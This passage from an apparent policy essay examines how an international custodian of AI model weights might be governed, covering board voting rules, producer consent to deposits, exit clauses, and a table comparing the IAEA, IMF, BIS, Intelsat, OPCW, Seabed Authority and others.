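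Neither circumstance fits a custodian very well. A release would have real effects, and a producer could not get its weights back by leaving. But the potential loss would shrink with time, because a model that is valuable today may be ordinary in a year. A producer could also stop making new deposits if the board treated it badly, so if it were outvoted it would lose control of some ageing models but not of its whole industry. Equal votes are therefore more acceptable here than they would be for money or territory, though they are still a larger concession than the General Assembly required.

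Producers' consent matters more for deposits than for release. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* assumes that nobody can force a country to follow a collective decision, and finds that unanimity is then the best rule under a wide range of conditions. That assumption fits deposits well, because a board can't make a producer hand over a model by outvoting it, but it doesn't fit release, because the custodian already has the file. A charter could therefore require each producer's agreement to the terms of its new deposits while denying producers a veto over models already in the vault.

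Weak states also need a reason to join. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that powerful founders attract them by offering either vetoes or a right to leave. They find exit clauses in 41 percent of organisations that require unanimity, 57 percent of those with equal votes and majority decisions, and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. When the IMF began, an adviser to the US State Department argued that the large members would use their votes with restraint because small ones could withdraw.

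The right to leave would be nearly worthless to a custodian's recipients. A state that left in protest after losing a vote would give up its insurance just when it needed it, and the producer would lose nothing. Leaving might work as a threat if many recipients acted together and took their business to another country's AI companies. The ability to prevent a vote against it would protect a single recipient much more than a right to leave.

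### The existing bodies on the five tests

The table compares the main cases. In the table, producers are the states that supply the fuel, money or technology, and recipients are the states that need it. The Intelsat entry is based on the 1973 rules, and the Seabed Authority entry applies when the technical commission has recommended approval.

| Body | Can producers stop a release alone? | Can recipients protect it? | What happens in deadlock? | Who controls the rules and the head? | Did producers join? |
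|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | No single state can | Only with a majority of the Board | Material stays where it is | Two thirds of members must accept amendments; Board and Conference choose the head | Yes, but they chose what to offer |
| IAEA fuel bank | No Board vote on release | Yes, unless the Board is considering a safeguards issue | An official decides, with no deadline | Board sets the criteria and helps choose the head | Yes, as donors; nobody has used it |
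| IMF | No single state can block a loan | No, they have less than half the votes | Old quotas stay in force | United States can block amendments; simple majority picks the head | Yes |
| BIS | Founders lack a majority, but a central bank can object to operations in its currency | No guaranteed right to service | Chair breaks ties | Any three founding governors can block amendments; Board picks the head | Yes, with permanent seats |
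| Intelsat | The largest investor needed three allies | Only if nearly all stayed united | Existing satellites kept working | Two thirds of states for amendments; Board and Assembly chose the head | Yes, after years of American control |
| OPCW | No, blocking takes 14 of 41 members | They can block, but struggle to win a yes vote | Council takes no action | One state can defeat an amendment; a third of members removed the head in 2002 | Yes |
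| Seabed Authority | No, rejection needs a majority in every chamber | Yes, with half of their own chamber | The plan counts as approved | Consensus for amendments; Council proposes the head | Most did, but not the United States |
| Global Environment Facility | Large donors can | They can block, but not approve | No money without agreement | Consensus for amendments | Yes, and they decide how much to give |
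| MacAskill's AI project | The United States can | No | Weights stay encrypted | United States can block amendments | Untested |

The IAEA fuel bank and Seabed Authority rules protect a release best, and neither requires the board to approve it. Both also depend heavily on a technical judgement made before the board is involved, by the Director General at the fuel bank and by the commission at the Seabed Authority.

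Powerful states also joined most of these bodies without a veto over every individual decision. The last column overstates how strongly this evidence applies to a custodian, because many of the producers could still decide how much to contribute.
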